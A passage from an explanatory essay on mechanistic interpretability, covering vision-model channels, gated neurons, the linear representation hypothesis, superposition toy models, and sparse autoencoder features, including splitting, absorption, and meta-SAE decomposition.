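A label also doesn't explain how a channel works. The Circuits thread, a series of articles that began in 2020, tried to explain this for the channels of InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, the article that introduced the approach, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues reported edge and curve detectors in the early layers and detectors for things like floppy ears and wheels in later ones.

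The curve detectors are probably the best example. Each channel in the family responds to curved edges at a different orientation. A researcher can draw an artificial curve, turn it slowly, and watch one channel's activation fall as another's rises. The researcher can also check the weights, since a filter that detects a curve should have positive weights on earlier detectors for short edges that lie along the curve and negative weights on those for edges that cut across it.

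This is better evidence than a match with a label, because the activations and the weights are separate sources that support the same account. If the channel were an arbitrary mixture, we would not expect its weights to lay out the shape of a curve.

Curves are an easy case, however, because people can guess in advance how to build a curve detector out of edges, which they can't do for a ski resort detector. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) credits this line of work with significant success in explaining many vision neurons and how they combine. It also calls neurons that respond to several distinct concepts a major obstacle, and *Zoom In* had warned that such neurons exist.

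### Are the channels of larger networks easier to read?

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks have clearer units. They might, because a network with more channels has less need to use one channel for several purposes. The study covered 767 randomly chosen units from nine models, which ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to one with 89 million. Some models were trained on about a million pictures and others on 400 million.

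Zimmermann and colleagues averaged each channel's grid to get its activation. In each trial, a participant saw nine pictures that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it very weakly or negatively, then had to say which of two new pictures activated it more. People were right about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most differences between the models were not statistically significant. The newest designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

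The 80% comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new pictures were also close to the extremes. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by drawing the new pictures from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell sharply, and it fell nearly to chance when the example pictures were synthetic images optimized to activate the unit. People could recognize what a unit responds to at its most extreme but had little understanding of how it behaves the rest of the time.

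One possible explanation is that a unit might respond to one thing at its highest activations and to something else at slightly lower ones, which would make the example pictures misleading. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the distribution of activations had a single smooth peak, with no sign of separate groups at the top. This makes the explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, since two kinds of picture can easily produce overlapping activations.

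Network Dissection counted the distinct concepts matched across a whole layer, which gave wide layers more chances to match something. Deeper networks matched more concepts by this count, which seemed to show that bigger networks were more readable. When Zhou and colleagues divided the count by the number of channels, VGG-16 had more distinct concepts per channel than the much deeper ResNet.

Later results are mixed. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses automatic measures in place of human participants and finds large differences between common models. Vision transformers usually score low, but so do smaller and weaker convolutional networks, which suggests that size may help among convolutional networks. Cammarata, who trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes, says they are broadly legible at every size.

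The most recent human tests agree better with Zimmermann and colleagues. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) asked 377 people to predict where SAE features respond in a picture and to describe those features. The features came from six vision transformers, four of them foundation models, which learn from broad data for general use. The foundation models were generally harder to interpret than models of the same size trained on labeled pictures, and a model's performance was unrelated to how easy it was to interpret. Because the study tested SAE features, it is only indirect evidence about channels and neurons.

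Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes meaning lines up with individual units. They take the better-than-chance results as a sign that this assumption isn't entirely misguided, which seems about right. Scoring 80% on an easy task is a reason to keep studying channels, but it wouldn't persuade anyone who already preferred directions as the unit.

### Neurons in language models

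Neurons in a language model have no grid of values to reduce to one number. Their nonlinear function varies between models and affects how readable they are. When Anthropic used a function called SoLU in its language models, the share of MLP neurons for which a person could quickly suggest a meaning rose from 35% to 60%, with no loss of performance, according to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary on the forum LessWrong. This is what one would expect if the nonlinear function affects whether meaning lines up with neurons, but SoLU may also have made some already obscure features even harder to find.

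Many current models, including the Llama family, use gated neurons. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, describe each one by three vectors of weights. Two of them read from $x$, the residual stream after a normalization step:

$$g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x, \qquad u = w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$$

Here $g$ is the gate's reading and $u$ is the input reading. The neuron's activation is

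$$a = \text{Swish}(g) \cdot u, \qquad \text{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

and the neuron adds $a \cdot w_{\text{out}}$ to the residual stream. For large positive $g$, Swish is close to $g$ itself, so the gate is open and the input reading passes through. For large negative $g$, Swish is close to zero and the gate is shut. (This is the "Swi" in SwiGLU, the usual name for the design.) Each neuron multiplies only its own two readings, so a rotation would mix up the pairs, and the argument from the nonlinear function still applies.

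The fixed output vector is an advantage when a description should cover both what activates a unit and what the unit does, because the weights give direct evidence about both. Gerstner and Schütze compared the reading and output vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models. In one Llama model, about a quarter of the neurons write in roughly the same or the opposite direction to one they read from, and the share reaches half in some early-middle layers. Most of these neurons strengthen something already present. In OLMo-7B, for example, one neuron promotes the word "review" when the residual stream already points towards "review".

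The two reading vectors are usually close to right angles, but Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which both detect the same concept rather than two unrelated ones. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but each is 45 degrees from (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) for both readings would respond strongly to any point with a large enough first coordinate. If it instead uses (1, 0) for the gate and (0, 1) for the input, its activation is strongly positive only when both coordinates are positive, which picks out (1, 1) more precisely.

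Gerstner and Schütze's detailed examples are favorable because they come from the model's last layers and the researchers picked neurons they expected to be interpretable.

Gated neurons create a complication that ReLU neurons don't have, because their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive:

| Gate reading | Input reading | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
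| −4 | 3 | −0.2 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 |

A positive activation adds the output vector to the residual stream and a negative one subtracts it, so the same neuron can have opposite effects in different contexts. The choice of sign is arbitrary, because reversing both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ reverses the sign of every activation but leaves the neuron's contribution unchanged. A researcher who looks only at the highest activations therefore studies only one sign, which may not be the more important one.

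Shone and Dunlap give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that promotes the word "John" in two unrelated settings, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its output vector, and its positive activations reveal little about this role.

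A neuron's positive and negative activations sometimes have related meanings. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that promotes "when" at negative activations, if the model predicts some word about time but not yet "when". At positive activations, if the model predicts no word about time, the neuron suppresses "when" further, so one description could cover both signs. Another neuron, which deals with the word "again", is harder to cover with one description. Its strong positive activations often fall on punctuation before words like "meanwhile" or "instead", while its strong negative ones have no obvious connection to "again".

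Some researchers therefore describe each sign separately. Cammarata counts "neuron poles". *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to his essay, defines a pole as each sign of a neuron's activation. Counting poles doubles the number of units and departs slightly from the idea of using the network's own parts, because the researcher makes the division between them. With the gate held fixed, the activation passes smoothly through zero as the input reading changes sign, and both signs share the same output vector. In practice the division often does little harm. For many of the neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined in detail, one sign reaches much larger values than the other and is often easier to interpret.

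## The view that directions are the units

If a network stores its concepts as combinations of neurons, we should expect some neurons to respond to unrelated things, as the toy layer's first neuron does to the dog and the car. On the view that directions are the units, a neuron is one direction among many, and it has a clear meaning only if a concept happens to lie along it.

### From distributed representations to a hypothesis

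This idea is older than modern networks. By the 1980s, researchers distinguished local codes, in which one neuron stands for one concept, from distributed codes, in which a concept is a pattern across many neurons. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, build on a definition that the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave in 1990, in which a representation $\Psi$ combines concepts by adding their patterns:

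$$\Psi(A \text{ and } B) = \Psi(A) + \Psi(B)$$

They tried this on an image network with a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both. The activations for the first two, added together, came close to the activations for the third. The result held over ten such examples, but not when they added the pixels of the pictures instead. Addition can't fully explain how networks represent combinations, though, because "a blue triangle and a red square" has the same sum as "a blue square and a red triangle".

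Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, challenged the view that individual neurons are the units. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and collected the images that most activated single neurons, then did the same for directions with random weights. Both kinds of collection seemed to have a theme. For instance, one neuron preferred digits with a round lower stroke, and one random direction preferred digits with a loop at the lower left. AlexNet gave similar results. They concluded that the meaning is in the space of activations as a whole rather than in the individual neurons.

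This evidence is thin because Szegedy and colleagues judged a few top images by eye. Zhou and colleagues later found a direction whose top image patches consistently looked like heads, but over the whole image collection it matched heads less well than a single channel did. The conclusion would also be odd for an advocate of directions, because if every random direction is as meaningful as a neuron, there is no reason to prefer any direction to another.

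Word vectors provide a better argument, because particular directions stand out in them. In some language models, taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", which suggests a direction for gender. The pattern is less general than this example implies. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one set of word vectors, GloVe, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

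*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to neural networks in general. It gives several reasons to expect networks to represent concepts as directions. The best is probably that directions are easy for the next layer to use. A layer begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so a neuron can pick up any direction in the previous layer in one step. A concept stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to extract. The view also applies to the residual stream, where no nonlinear function acts on each entry separately.

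This became known as the linear representation hypothesis. Lee and colleagues count 612 papers that used the term by the end of 2025, up from five by the end of 2022, and complain that many assume the hypothesis without testing it. The strong version, that networks use directions to represent all their concepts, seems to be false because some concepts, such as the days of the week, need more than one dimension. The weak version, that networks represent some concepts this way, is nearly impossible to refute, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test wasn't one of them. Lee and colleagues would replace both versions with claims that each cover one concept in one layer of one model on one dataset.

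### What "linear" means

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes three things researchers mean by a linear representation. The first is that pairs differing only in the concept, such as king and queen or man and woman, all differ along the same direction. The second is that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept without changing others.

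They tested these ideas on a Llama model with 7 billion parameters. At its last step, the model compares its final activations $\lambda(x)$ for the text so far with an output vector $\gamma(y)$ for each possible next word:

$$P(y \mid x) \propto \exp\big(\lambda(x) \cdot \gamma(y)\big)$$

Park and colleagues found that, for 26 of 27 concepts, the differences between paired output vectors aligned with a shared direction much more than the differences between random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish words also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, but the gender direction did not. When they added a gender vector to the model's activations for "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five. In a test of side effects, the gender vector didn't make "King" more likely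 relative to "king".

These are good results, but they concern the end of the network, where the activations are used directly to choose a word. Lee and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't extend to earlier layers. Researchers usually find the clearest directions in the middle of a network, and nobody has explained this mismatch.

### Probes, concept activation vectors and steering vectors

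To find a direction, a researcher has to supply the concept. A linear probe needs labeled examples, such as pictures marked "dog" or "not dog". The researcher runs them through the network, records the activations $a$ in one layer, and fits a weight vector $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$P(\text{dog}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + c)}}$$

matches the labels as well as possible. The direction is $w$.

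TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, starts in much the same way. To study stripes, a researcher collects some striped pictures and some random ones and trains a linear classifier to tell their activations apart. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. TCAV then measures whether a small step along $v$ would raise the network's score for a class, such as zebra:

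$$S(x) = \nabla h_{\text{zebra}}(a(x)) \cdot v$$

Here $h_{\text{zebra}}$ is the zebra score as a function of the layer's activations. The TCAV result is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive. A high share can occur by chance. If the later layers were almost linear, the gradient would be nearly the same for every picture, so even a random direction would give a share close to 0% or 100%. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the vector with many sets of random pictures and check that the result is stable.

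A steering vector needs contrasting examples but no classifier. The usual recipe subtracts one average from another:

$$v = \text{mean}(a \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(a \mid \text{concept absent})$$

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that take pictures and text, uses vectors of this kind to try to make a model caption a picture of one class as if it showed another. The ideal contrast is a pair of inputs that differ in a single concept, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) defines a steering vector as the difference between the representations of such a pair. Park and colleagues say that suitable pairs of prompts are hard to find, so they built their vectors from single words.

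The choice of examples matters because concepts occur together. If French text is more often about men than the text it is compared with, a probe for French can learn to use signs of maleness, and an average over French text will also include them. A direction built from matched words like "king" and "roi" avoids this problem, since both words refer to men.

Even with perfect examples, the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) illustrates with the concepts "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on this, suppose a layer stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Reading along (1, 0) gives 0.6 for "happy" alone, which is a false sign of a cat. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy", and the probe (0, 1.25) does the reverse. Now add either of the two cat vectors to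 the layer:

| Vector added | Change in "cat" reading | Change in "happy" reading |
|---|---|---|
| Storage direction (1, 0) | +1 | 0 |
| Probe (1, −0.75) | +1.56 | −0.94 |

A probe may detect "cat" perfectly, yet adding its weights to the activations may also make the cat in the output unhappy. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) warns of this kind of side effect. Calling the unit "the cat direction" is therefore ambiguous, because there may be one direction for storing the concept and another for reading it.

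### How to fit three concepts into two numbers

Two numbers have room for only two directions at right angles, and a layer with 4,000 neurons has room for only 4,000. Networks probably have a use for many more concepts than that. Elhage and colleagues studied how a network could store the extra ones, using a model small enough to analyze completely. The input $x$ lists the strengths of the concepts, the matrix $W$ compresses them into a shorter list $h$, and the model tries to recover the original:

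$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction of one concept. The entries of $W^T W$ measure how much each concept contributes to a readout along another concept's direction.

With three equally important and equally rare concepts in two dimensions, the best arrangement is to spread them evenly, 120 degrees apart:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 & -0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^T W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

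Set $b$ to zero and give each concept a strength of 1 when it is present. The readings are then:

| Concepts present | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one of the three concepts is present, the overlap between directions produces negative readings for the other two, and the ReLU removes them, so the recovery is perfect. When two are present, each reduces the other's reading by half. When all three are present, they cancel out, and the layer looks the same as when none is present.

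Whether this is a good trade depends on how often concepts occur together. The obvious alternative is to give two concepts their own dimensions and drop the third, which causes a squared error of 1 whenever the third is present. If each concept is present with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average error from dropping is $p$. The triangle makes no error unless at least two concepts are present. Its error is 0.5 for exactly two and 3 for all three, so on average it is

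$$3p^2(1-p) \times 0.5 + p^3 \times 3 = 1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$$

| Probability of each concept | Error from dropping one | Error from the triangle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.017 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |

The triangle's error is slightly larger for common concepts but about 66 times smaller for concepts present 1% of the time, because two rare concepts hardly ever coincide. Most concepts are rare. For instance, very few words in a large collection of text refer to Martin Luther King, an example from Elhage and colleagues.

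The ReLU is essential here. For a version of the model without one, Elhage and colleagues write the loss roughly as

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i \rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j \left(W_j \cdot W_i\right)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of concept $i$. The first sum shrinks as the model represents more concepts, and the second, the interference, grows as their directions overlap. Without a ReLU, it never pays to store more concepts than there are dimensions. With one, negative overlaps cost nothing when a single concept is present, and a slightly negative $b$ can remove small positive overlaps too.

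Trained models behaved as this analysis predicts. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were common, it stored the two most important at right angles and did not store the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

Layers with thousands of dimensions have far more room, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues use a result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. If at most $K$ of $N$ concepts are present at once, the number of dimensions $M$ has to exceed roughly

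$$K \log\frac{N}{K}$$

up to a constant factor. For ten concepts out of a million, this is about 115.

Real concepts are not independent. In the toy model, concepts that tend to appear together take directions at right angles if there is room. If not, the model may store only their sum, leaving neither concept with a direction of its own.

Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Overlapping directions also make connections harder to interpret, since a weight may link two concepts only because their directions overlap with others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such weights a central obstacle to moving from explaining single examples to explaining a model in general.

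### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

If a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several concepts, but a neuron can also be polysemantic for other reasons, as in the dog and car example. *Toy Models of Superposition* tests for superposition by checking whether $W^T W$ is invertible. It is invertible in the dog and car example, so rotating the layer would give each concept its own axis. In the triangle example, $W^T W$ maps the input (1, 1, 1) to zero, so it isn't invertible, and no rotation can give three concepts separate axes in two dimensions.

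Whether "cat" and "happy" are in superposition depends on the definition. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues count any linear representation as superposition if some of its directions are not at right angles, which includes this pair. The pair does not qualify under Elhage and colleagues' definition, because two concepts fit in two dimensions and the right probes separate them completely.

Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which such neurons arose from noise or from a penalty that encourages sparse activations, even though the network had enough dimensions for its features. A neuron may also seem polysemantic because the observer lacks the concept that connects its inputs. For example, someone who had never heard of entropy might be puzzled by a neuron that responds both to heating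 and to the mixing of two gases.

A researcher's next step depends on the cause. If the concepts merely lie at an angle to the neurons, a rotation is enough, but superposition requires more directions than there are neurons.

### Are directions easier to interpret than neurons?

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, using an early 256-neuron layer of the image classifier ResNet50. They grouped pictures by their activations with K-means clustering and took the center of each cluster as a direction. They scored each direction or neuron by taking the five pictures that activated it most and measuring their similarity with a second network that imitates human judgments of similarity.

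The cluster directions scored higher on average than the neurons and the directions from the other methods tested. They scored as well with 512 directions as with 128. In an automated version of Zimmermann and colleagues' test, in which the second network replaced the human participants, directions did better than neurons even when the pictures were far from the extremes. The advantage was largest for simple similarities of color and smaller for object category.

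Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from the visual cortex of monkeys and in human brain scans. In the scans, cluster directions also matched better across people and sessions than single measurement points did.

However, K-means has a built-in advantage on this score. It groups pictures with similar activations, and in early layers such pictures tend to look alike, so it might find coherent directions in almost any network. Directions also beat neurons in untrained networks, so the gap can't show that training stored concepts in superposition. The automated score also agreed only moderately with people's judgments, and only for early layers, so the study provides little evidence about the later layers where researchers would look for concepts like "dog".

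A later theoretical account, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, explains why meaningful directions might exist in the first place. It assumes that a set of hidden variables $z$, such as whether an elephant is present, generates each picture. The first step is a theorem about classifiers, which Klindt and colleagues set out in their 2025 preprint. Under certain assumptions about the data, if training reaches the best possible solution, the activations are a linear function of the hidden variables:

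$$a = \Phi z$$

Each column of $\Phi$ is then the direction of one variable. The second step is to recover $z$ from $a$, which is possible with compressed sensing if only a few variables are active at a time. The last step is to check whether the recovered variables are interpretable, using human or automated tests.

The first two steps make partly conflicting assumptions, as the preprint acknowledges. The theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, whereas superposition means having fewer dimensions than variables. It also assumes that the variables are dense, while compressed sensing needs them to be sparse. Real training also rarely reaches the best possible solution. The account makes it less surprising that networks with so many nonlinear steps develop meaningful directions, but it doesn't prove that any particular network stores its concepts in superposition.

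### Choosing among infinitely many directions

The main objection to treating directions as units is that there are infinitely many, and a probe can find one that the network never uses. For example, if a layer has 4,096 values and a researcher has 3,000 labeled examples, a probe can almost always separate the examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Testing the probe on new examples exposes this overfitting, but it can't show whether the network uses the direction, which was the problem with the refusal classifier.

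A probe can also do poorly when the information is present. Lee and colleagues describe a study of a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Probes for whether a piece was black or white were right 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. One can work out a piece's color from its owner and whose turn it is, but not with a weighted sum. The researcher had to guess the right concept to find the direction.

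Intervening on a direction is a better test of whether the network uses it, and Park and colleagues' gender vector passed this test. But superposition makes clean interventions harder. In the triangle, adding the first concept's direction lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each, which weakens either one if it is present. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) makes the same point with three concepts in two dimensions. Separate reading directions solved the problem for "cat" and "happy", but they can't once there are more concepts than dimensions. The claim that one can change a concept without affecting any other, if meant exactly, therefore conflicts with the claim that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions.

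The network's own weights could define a finite set of directions, one for each neuron in the next layer. The network certainly computes these directions, since each of those neurons takes a particular weighted sum of the current layer's activations. But this makes the next layer's neurons the units, and they may be as mixed as the neurons in the current layer.

Elhage and colleagues count only some directions as units. They treat "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as a mixture. Their preferred working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with its own neuron. This is a strange basis for the view that directions are the units, because it uses the neurons of an imaginary network to decide which directions count in a real one. It also gives no procedure for finding those directions.

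If concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time, a sparse autoencoder might be able to recover their directions without labels.

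## The view that sparse autoencoder features are the units

On this view, a layer's activations on a given token are the sum of a few meaningful directions. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild the activations from as few features as possible, so its features might be those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let $x$ be a layer's activations on one token. The encoder computes the list $f$ of feature activations:

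$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

This is the earlier formula with a fixed vector $b_{\text{pre}}$ subtracted from $x$ first. The early designs use a ReLU for $g$, so a negative constant in $b_{\text{enc}}$ sets a threshold that a feature's weighted sum must exceed for the feature to be active.

The decoder adds up the active features:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

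Here $d_i$, the feature's decoder direction, is column $i$ of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to make the following loss small across a large collection of activations:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the total activation multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher chooses. Each $d_i$ must have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could double a direction's length and halve its activation, which would halve the penalty on that activation without changing the reconstruction. Neither term depends on what the features mean or on what the rest of the network does with $x$.

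The penalty on activation size makes the SAE systematically understate its activations. Suppose a single feature with an activation of 10 would rebuild $x$ perfectly. The loss is then $(10 - f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 10 - \lambda/2$. Newer designs avoid this by replacing the penalty. TopK SAEs keep the $k$ largest activations on each token and set the rest to zero, BatchTopK SAEs do the same across a batch of tokens, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave any value above it unchanged.

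Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, forced each row of the encoder to equal the matching decoder direction, but in most later SAEs the two can differ. In those SAEs, the encoder row determines the feature's activation on each token, and the decoder direction determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction.

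A feature is more than a direction because its threshold sets weak readings, like the sofa's in the toy layer, to zero. In a TopK SAE, whether a feature is active also depends on how strongly the other features respond to the same token.

The researcher also has to choose the dictionary's size. The loss is little help, because a larger dictionary generally gives a better reconstruction.

### The case made in 2023

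Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small language models. They used a language model to predict each feature's activations on new text from a description of the feature, then scored the feature by how well the predictions correlated with its actual activations. In early layers, SAE features scored far higher than single entries of the residual stream, random directions, and the components found by two older statistical methods, PCA and ICA. The advantage shrank with depth. By layer 4, ICA did about as well, and in the final layer the SAE was barely better than the alternatives. The absolute scores were also modest, with the first five features in the layer 1 dictionary scoring between −0.11 and 0.57.

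Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) made the more detailed case in *Towards Monosemanticity*. They trained SAEs on eight billion activation vectors from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, about the simplest language model that has neurons. The dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and most of the analysis used one with 4,096.

One of those features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The feature's direction has sizable weights on 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activations correlate most strongly with the feature's responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

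One of the researchers, without knowing which units were neurons, scored how interpretable 162 features and neurons were, using samples from the whole range of their activations. A score above 8 meant that a unit was quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis about it. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. In an automated test, a language model used each unit's description to guess which tokens the unit would make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

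The second test is informative because the SAE wasn't trained on how the activations affect the output. If a feature's effect on the output fits what activates it, this is evidence that the network uses the feature and that the SAE hasn't just summarized patterns in the text. For example, removing the Arabic feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script.

Bricken and colleagues also measured how much of the layer the SAE captures. When they replaced the neurons' activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model kept 79% of the benefit it gets from the layer, or 94.5% with the largest dictionary. When they trained a second transformer from a different random start, the typical feature had a counterpart there with a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron.

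These are impressive results for 2023, but the setting was favorable. The model had only one layer, so a feature acted almost directly on the output and its effect was easy to read. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features, which were active very rarely or never. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether a model is really composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

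### Do larger dictionaries find the same parts?

If a network has a definite set of parts, a large enough SAE might find all of them, and making it larger would then add nothing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones.

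"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses a method called SAE stitching to test whether a small SAE's set of features is complete. An SAE's output is a sum over features, so a researcher can take a feature from a large SAE and add it to a small one. If the feature carries information that the small SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the small SAE already has that information, the stitched SAE counts it twice and the error rises. For example, an SAE that correctly reconstructs (1, 0) will output (2, 0) if it gains an exact duplicate of the feature responsible.

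Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest, and adding such features to the smallest tended to reduce its reconstruction error. One of the 657 responds to the phrase "make sure". The smallest SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29 on text where this feature is active, about twice the increase for the second-smallest SAE, which has the feature.

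The small dictionary therefore misses some things altogether, and the misses showed no sign of stopping as dictionary size increased. The average error fell with each increase in size, from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest, although the number of features active on a typical token hardly changed after the first few sizes.

The remaining features in a larger SAE represent the same information as those in the smaller one, and Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups. Sometimes one broad feature in the smaller SAE had split into several narrow ones in the larger SAE. In other cases, one feature in the larger SAE resembled several in the smaller one, as if it had combined them.

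The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would combine concepts. Say a layer stores "blue" along (1, 0) and "square" along (0, 1), so a blue square gives (1, 1). Ignoring the slight shrinkage from the penalty, there are two ways to rebuild it:

| Features used | Activations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Blue" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| "Blue square", with direction (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

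The sparsity penalty favors features that combine concepts. With three colors and three shapes, a small dictionary might have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, while a larger one might have nine, one for each combination. The larger dictionary is sparser because each colored shape activates one feature instead of two, but its features contain no new information.

If features in large SAEs are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the 49,152 directions from one of the GPT-2 dictionaries and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 entries, of which about four were active for each direction. One of the original features responds to Albert Einstein. Its direction decomposes into entries for:

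- science and scientists;
- famous people;
- space and astronomy;
- Germany;
- electricity;
- words starting with a capital E.

A feature for rugby similarly breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland and words starting with R. To check that such lists make sense, Leask and colleagues showed a language model descriptions of one feature's parts and asked which of five features they belonged to. The model was right for 73% of 1,000 features, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-SAE's entries also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, which fits the idea that large dictionaries are partly built from the contents of small ones.

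The decomposition is less complete than the Einstein list suggests, because the meta-SAE accounts for only 55% of the variance in the feature directions. It also doesn't show that the network processes Einstein as a combination. A later layer might respond to the whole Einstein direction, in which case "Einstein" would be a unit of the computation even though its direction overlaps with "scientist" and "Germany". Still, many SAE features decompose into recognizable pieces, and anyone who claims that the features are atomic has to explain why.

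### Splitting and absorption

Bricken and colleagues had already seen single features split into several in larger dictionaries. Their 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three. One responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third, which at first puzzled the researchers, responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. Still larger dictionaries have many more base64 features, and one of these dictionaries has over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts.

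Bricken and colleagues did not think feature splitting was a problem. They guessed that the network has some ideal set of very specific features, which a smaller dictionary summarizes. If so, the exact size of the dictionary isn't very important. The combined features that Leask and colleagues found are harder to explain this way, since "blue square" is not simply a more detailed version of "blue". Bricken and colleagues had also noticed that features merge as well as split when the dictionary grows.

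Absorption is a worse problem because it makes a feature's label misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) mentions a feature for words that start with L alongside a feature for the word "lion". Both should activate on "lion", but the general feature may not.

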